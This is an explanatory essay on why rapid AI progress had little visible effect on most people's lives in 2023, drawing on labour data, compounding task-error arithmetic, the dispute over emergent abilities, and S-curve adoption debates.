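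Their explanation is that beginners need supervision and advice, which are harder to give from a distance. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) describes supporting evidence from a large American company. Younger workers there lost the most feedback when they sat apart from their colleagues, and the company still preferred experienced people for teams spread across locations after its offices reopened. Emanuel and her two co-authors estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

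Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports a similar result for pay. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less than others, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

The timing of the early decline in junior hiring fits remote work better than AI. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and few employers had reorganised anything around ChatGPT by early 2023. But remote work arrived in 2020, so it less easily explains why the gap in the ADP data was still growing in 2026. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied Lambert and Schindler's method to their own data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. Remote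 work and interest rates could have caused much of the early decline, with AI adding to it later.

The economists disagree mainly about 2024 and later. Even the Stanford group's evidence only weakly supports the claim that AI left many young people without jobs in 2023.

### The national figures for 2023

American unemployment stayed below 4% throughout 2023, and employers added more than two million jobs. Output per hour worked, the usual measure of productivity, rose by 1.2% after falling in 2022, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. Later revisions raised that estimate by several tenths of a percentage point, which is more than the 0.2% gain in the example above, so an effect of that size would be impossible to detect.

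Recovery from a bad 2022 explains the rise more simply than AI does, because less than a tenth of workers had an employer that reported using AI. None of the studies above traces any part of the year's growth in productivity or jobs to AI. As far as anyone can tell, the economists at the Darden business school who had expected AI to have no effect on the national figures in 2023 were right.

Announced layoffs also suggest that AI had little effect on jobs. American employers announced about 720,000 job cuts in 2023, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, and attributed only a little over 4,000 of them to AI. Companies may hide the real reason for a cut or blame a fashionable one, but the true number would have to be many times higher to matter nationally.

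The ADP data showed no widespread loss of jobs even by June 2026. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had grown by about 4%.

### Whose circumstances had changed by the end of 2023?

Freelance writers and illustrators are the clearest cases of people losing income to AI. About a million Americans, or 0.4% of adults, work as writers, editors, translators, artists or graphic designers. Many are employees, and most freelancers probably lost little, so the number who lost a noticeable part of their income must be much smaller.

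In the Census survey, firms that used AI employed at most about 9% of all workers. Of those workers, 2.8% were at a firm whose headcount had risen or fallen because of AI. So at most about one employee in 400 worked at a firm where AI had changed the number of jobs, and most of these people kept the job they had.

Young people who failed to find a first job are harder to count. Roughly 3% of adults were aged 22 to 25 and worked in the more exposed occupations. If the two-point gap in the national survey were real and entirely due to AI, it would represent less than 0.1% of adults.

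These groups together make up fewer than one American adult in 100. The estimate leaves out people whose only change was in a service they used, such as bank customers who now had to deal with a chatbot. About a fifth of the firms using AI had virtual agents. That is about 1% of all firms, but a large bank or airline can have millions of customers. Many companies had installed such agents before ChatGPT, so their customers' experience may not have changed in 2023. Even if this group was much larger than the others, the evidence on jobs, pay and output does not suggest that the median adult passed the fourth test that year.

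## Why can fast technical progress look slow from one year to the next?

GPT-4 clearly outscored the model that most people had tried, yet by the end of 2023 most American adults had never used a chatbot and very few had seen their work or income change. Four things may explain why fast technical progress can have so little visible effect. An improvement may be useless in practice until it passes a threshold, and a useful product may take years to reach most people. People may also use AI without recognising it, or get used to a change so quickly that they hardly remember life without it.

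If progress looks slow because of thresholds or slow adoption, the median adult's life really has changed little so far. But if she doesn't recognise AI or has got used to it, her life has changed more than she thinks.

### Small gains on long tasks

Suppose an AI system has to complete ten steps to book a holiday, and a mistake in any of them ruins the booking. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the booking with probability p^10. The table shows this probability for four successive models, along with their probability of completing a 50-step task.

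| Success on one step | Success on ten steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% |

The score on one step rises by 10 points, then 5, then 3, so anyone who follows only that score will think progress is slowing. Yet success on the ten-step task rises by more than 20 points each time. A traveller may still get no benefit from the first three models, because even the third ruins 40% of bookings. If she accepts the fourth model's failure rate of just under one in five, a usable travel agent will seem to have appeared suddenly.

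Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level s. The length H, in steps, is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model that gets 99% of single steps right has an even chance (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that rises to about 138 steps. This gain of half a percentage point on a short test therefore doubles the length of task the model can manage. This is how METR's time horizons can keep doubling while scores on short benchmarks rise by less and less.

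GPT-3.5 solved 57% of school mathematics problems and GPT-4 solved 92%, a large gain of this kind. By the same calculation, the chance of getting all ten answers on a worksheet right rose from 0.4% to 43%. Despite that improvement, a parent who wanted all ten to be right still could not rely on the answers.

The formula assumes that a model is equally accurate at every step and never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested actual models by giving them a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

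Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes led to new ones. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors. Reasoning models were not affected in this way, and they could also do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions when it had to answer immediately, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The simple formula therefore explains why small gains matter better than it predicts how much they matter for a particular model.

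### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers disagree about whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

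Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers marked the answers had produced many of these jumps. They started from a model's loss, the measure of prediction error that OpenAI had used to forecast part of GPT-4's performance. If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, the chance p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too:

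p = e^(−loss)

If each token is right with probability p, an answer of k tokens is completely right with a probability of about p^k, as in the holiday booking. The average number of wrong tokens is about k(1 − p), which is proportional to the error rate per token. The table shows the difference for a four-digit answer in which each digit is one token.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Completely correct answers | Average number of wrong digits |
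|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 6% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |

The number of wrong digits falls by 1.6 each time, while the share of perfect answers hardly moves at first and then shoots up.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they gave models from the GPT-3 family multiplication and addition problems. Performance on the longer answers jumped under all-or-nothing marking but improved smoothly when the same answers were given partial credit. When the researchers set many more problems, the small models got a few completely right. On a short test, such a model may score zero and appear to lack the ability altogether.

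"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two marking schemes, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also made smooth improvement in image-recognition networks look sudden by counting a result as a success only if the network classified several images correctly.

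Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing marking often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. She jumps gradually higher, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as she gets close to a metre. Partial credit can also be misleading, as Berti and colleagues show with the sum 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000.

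Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that all sudden abilities are illusions, and some jumps seem to remain when the scoring method changes. Wei gives the example of writing words in the phonetic alphabet. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and colleagues in which two sets of exam scores still jumped under smoother measures, but they also report that Sun and Wang examined thousands of models and found no sharp jump on any of 12 benchmarks.

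Chance in training may explain some of the conflicting results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same kinds of small model many times from different random starting points. At many sizes, some runs learned the task well and others did badly, with few in between. A graph with only one run at each size can therefore show sudden or smooth improvement, depending on which runs it includes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

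The dispute matters more to forecasters than to ordinary users. A user who needs a correct sum sees no progress until the model gets it right, even if its errors have been shrinking for years. Partial credit can show that a model is getting closer to an ability, but not necessarily when the model will have it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine (2024), said that in this sense the abilities are "still unpredictable".

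Thresholds explain less about a whole population. People use AI for many different tasks and tolerate different failure rates, so each new model becomes good enough for some of these uses, and the individual jumps average out. Thresholds also cannot explain why people who had never tried a chatbot saw little change in 2023.

### Why the median person joins late

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Here is an invented example:

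| Year | Share of people using the product | New users per 100 people | Growth in the number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 2 | 12% | 7 | 140% |
| 3 | 28% | 16 | 133% |
| 4 | 51% | 23 | 82% |

The ratio of users to non-users multiplies by about 2.7 each year. This constant growth rate defines a logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of an S-curve. If that rate continued, the share of people using the technology would reach about 74% in the fifth year and 88% in the sixth.

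The median person joins only in the fourth year. In the second year, a newspaper could report that the number of users had more than doubled, although 88% of people still did not use the product. In the fourth year, an analyst could say that percentage growth was slowing, although more people joined than in any earlier year. Both would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from either growth rate when the typical person's life changed.

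Real products may not follow this curve to the top. The share of Americans who told Pew they had used ChatGPT rose by only about ten percentage points a year between early 2024 and early 2026, much more slowly than in the example. It is also hard to tell from the early part of a curve where it will level off.

Earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly. According to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, electricity took about four decades to go from 0% to 70% of American households, and the telephone took about six. Technologies have generally spread faster since then, but the time they take to reach the first 10% of households has not fallen.

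Reorganising work around a new technology can take decades. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared the slow effect of computers on productivity with electrification. Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still accounted for less than 5% of the capacity that drove machines in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

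At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Manufacturing productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened his power station.

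A company does not have to build a new factory to use a chatbot, so AI could spread faster than electric motors did. But if the chatbot only drafts letters that wait for the same manager's approval, the company is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts. To gain more, the company may have to change who does the work and who is responsible for mistakes.

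Andrew Ng, founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described a delay of this kind with GPT-4. He wrote in *Think Technology is Moving Fast?* at the end of 2024 that many applications had been theoretically possible with the March 2023 version of the model but only now had "significant early momentum". His examples were customer service, question answering and business process automation. He thought applications were by then advancing even faster than the technology, but he gave no figures.

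The 21-month delay supports nostalgebraist's argument that customers would not immediately know what to do with GPT-4. But better technology probably also caused part of the later growth in applications. Ng observed that models had become faster, cheaper and better at reasoning since March 2023. A customer-service system that was possible with the first GPT-4 may have been too expensive to run.

### AI that people do not recognise

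Embedded AI can affect people who believe they do not use AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and published the results in February 2023 in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. It found that 27% thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, 28% thought they did so about once a day or several times a week, and 44% did not think they interacted with it regularly.

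Pew also asked six multiple-choice questions about where people encounter AI. Most respondents (68%) knew that fitness trackers use it to analyse exercise and sleep, but only 51% knew that email services use it to identify spam. Three in ten got all six questions right. Since almost everyone with an email account has a spam filter, many people who thought they did not regularly interact with AI were probably wrong.

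People can also miss an improvement in a product they already use. Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 improved the results, but users still pasted text into the same box. Someone who translated a letter that year might have noticed a better translation without knowing that AI had improved it.

However, Pew's questions measured whether people knew which products contain AI. A person can benefit from a spam filter without knowing how it works, and learning that it uses AI does not change their life.

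ChatGPT, by contrast, may have made change look faster than it was. Its users knew they were using AI, and its success encouraged other companies to advertise the AI in their own products. Some people may therefore have thought that AI entered their lives in 2023, although they had only begun to notice it then.

### Getting used to new technology

People may also recognise a change when it happens and then stop thinking about it. The economist Noah Smith writes in *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (Noahpinion, 2023) that he barely notices how his world differs from one year to the next, and that the differences he does notice usually seem small and fun. But he is stunned when he compares the present with 1990, when he was a child.

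In 1990, drivers had to plan a route or ask for directions, and people who wanted to see what the Matterhorn looked like had to find a picture in a book. In 2003, Smith found one immediately with Google's image search. Phones later made it hard to get lost, and dating apps became the main way for couples to meet. Smith suspects that people play down such changes to avoid feeling overwhelmed by them, which the writer Alvin Toffler described in 1970 as "future shock".

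In *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, the essayist Freddie deBoer says he thinks recent changes seem small because they are small. He imagines moving one American from 1910 to 1960, and another from 1960 to 2010. The first probably came from a house without electricity or indoor plumbing, at a time when about 15% of babies died before their first birthday. By 1960 most homes had both, as well as a refrigerator, and infant mortality had fallen to 2.6%. The traveller from 1960 would mostly find better versions of familiar things in 2010. Infant mortality had fallen again, to 0.6%, but this saved far fewer children than the earlier decline.

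Smith and deBoer disagree partly because they count different things. Most of deBoer's examples concern health and physical comfort, while Smith's concern information and relationships. Indoor plumbing can be introduced only once, so deBoer's list makes almost any later period look less dramatic, as he partly acknowledges. Smith's list makes recent change look more dramatic because he chose areas that computers had changed.

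They agree that people adapt quickly. deBoer remembers the Nintendo 64 as revolutionary, but many people found the far more powerful PlayStation 5 Pro underwhelming. He thinks people get used to remarkable technology "at a relentless pace". This makes impressions a poor way to compare one year with another, no matter who is right about the past half-century.

Habituation is hard to test because someone who noticed no change may have got used to it or may never have experienced it. Surveys of behaviour help to separate the two, since people who are bored with ChatGPT can still report using it every day. Surveys found few daily users in 2023, so habituation can explain only a small part of why the year seemed ordinary to most people, and slow adoption explains much more.

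### Will adoption stay slow?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to keep spreading slowly. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. In a set of slides about the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

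Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor think most progress in generative AI so far has been in invention. An AI company can release a better model in months, but it cannot make a law firm change its procedures that quickly.

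They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools thoroughly before using them, even though testing slows adoption.

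Some critics accept that adoption has been slow so far. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first", but argues that this does not show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. The LessWrong version of the essay also accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields.

A stronger objection is that sufficiently capable AI would speed up its own adoption. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that AI able to work like a human employee would spread very quickly, because it could read a company's messages and documents within minutes. He took slow adoption as evidence that the models still lacked important abilities. On this view, adoption could accelerate suddenly once a model can do a whole job.

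If Patel is right about why adoption has been slow, the delay should shrink rapidly as models become more capable. The Princeton researchers' explanation implies that adopting even better models will still take time because of training, regulation and reorganisation. Patel's argument is more convincing for office work that an AI system can do entirely on a computer than for treating patients, which would still require a hospital's permission even if the system could read the hospital's documents in minutes.

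The early years would look much the same on either view, so we can't tell from 2023 which is right. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her forecasts of transformative AI, remarked on LessWrong that 2023 had brought the products she had pictured in 2021. For her, the year fit a forecast of fast progress, even though it surprised many people who had not been following the technology.

Programming provides the best evidence from 2026 for faster adoption. In roughly a month, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, went from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% to AI agents, according to Middle Layer's *Things Aren’t Changing That Fast* (2026). He called it the biggest change to his basic way of coding in about two decades. Karpathy is an AI expert, so other programmers may not have changed as quickly, but he guessed that at least 10% of engineers were having a similar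 experience. When Smith republished his 2023 essay, he wrote that AI had "radically altered" the software industry within a few months.

The blog Middle Layer nevertheless uses Karpathy's experience to argue that AI is spreading slowly. It says that most people who talk about AI work with it, and that a dentist, plumber or teacher would report little change. This is an impression rather than a survey result, but it fits the Census Bureau's finding that at most about a fifth of American firms used AI in the first half of 2026.

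Software also has unusual advantages because code is text, programmers can often test it immediately, and many can try a new tool without reorganising their company. Fast adoption of AI in software shows that people can change their routines within weeks when AI is useful and the obstacles are small, but not that AI can remove the larger obstacles in other occupations.

Radiology also shows why adoption should be separated from job losses. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Nine years later, according to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Because the hospital had adopted AI extensively, this is poor evidence that diffusion is slow, but it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can keep working in a field that uses a lot of AI.

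METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI may already be speeding up its own development. Critics of the normal-technology view can reasonably expect this to bring better models sooner, but customers will not necessarily adopt them faster. The best test of whether AI speeds up its own adoption will come from occupations in which workers cannot choose new tools for themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against predicting social effects from the technology alone. In a guide published by Normal Tech in September 2025, they point out that AI companions and some of the harm from overly agreeable chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened. These forecasting errors are a good reason to doubt confident predictions of sudden change, but they also make Narayanan and Kapoor's own timescale of decades uncertain. People could find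 important uses for AI in private life long before companies and governments reorganise around it.
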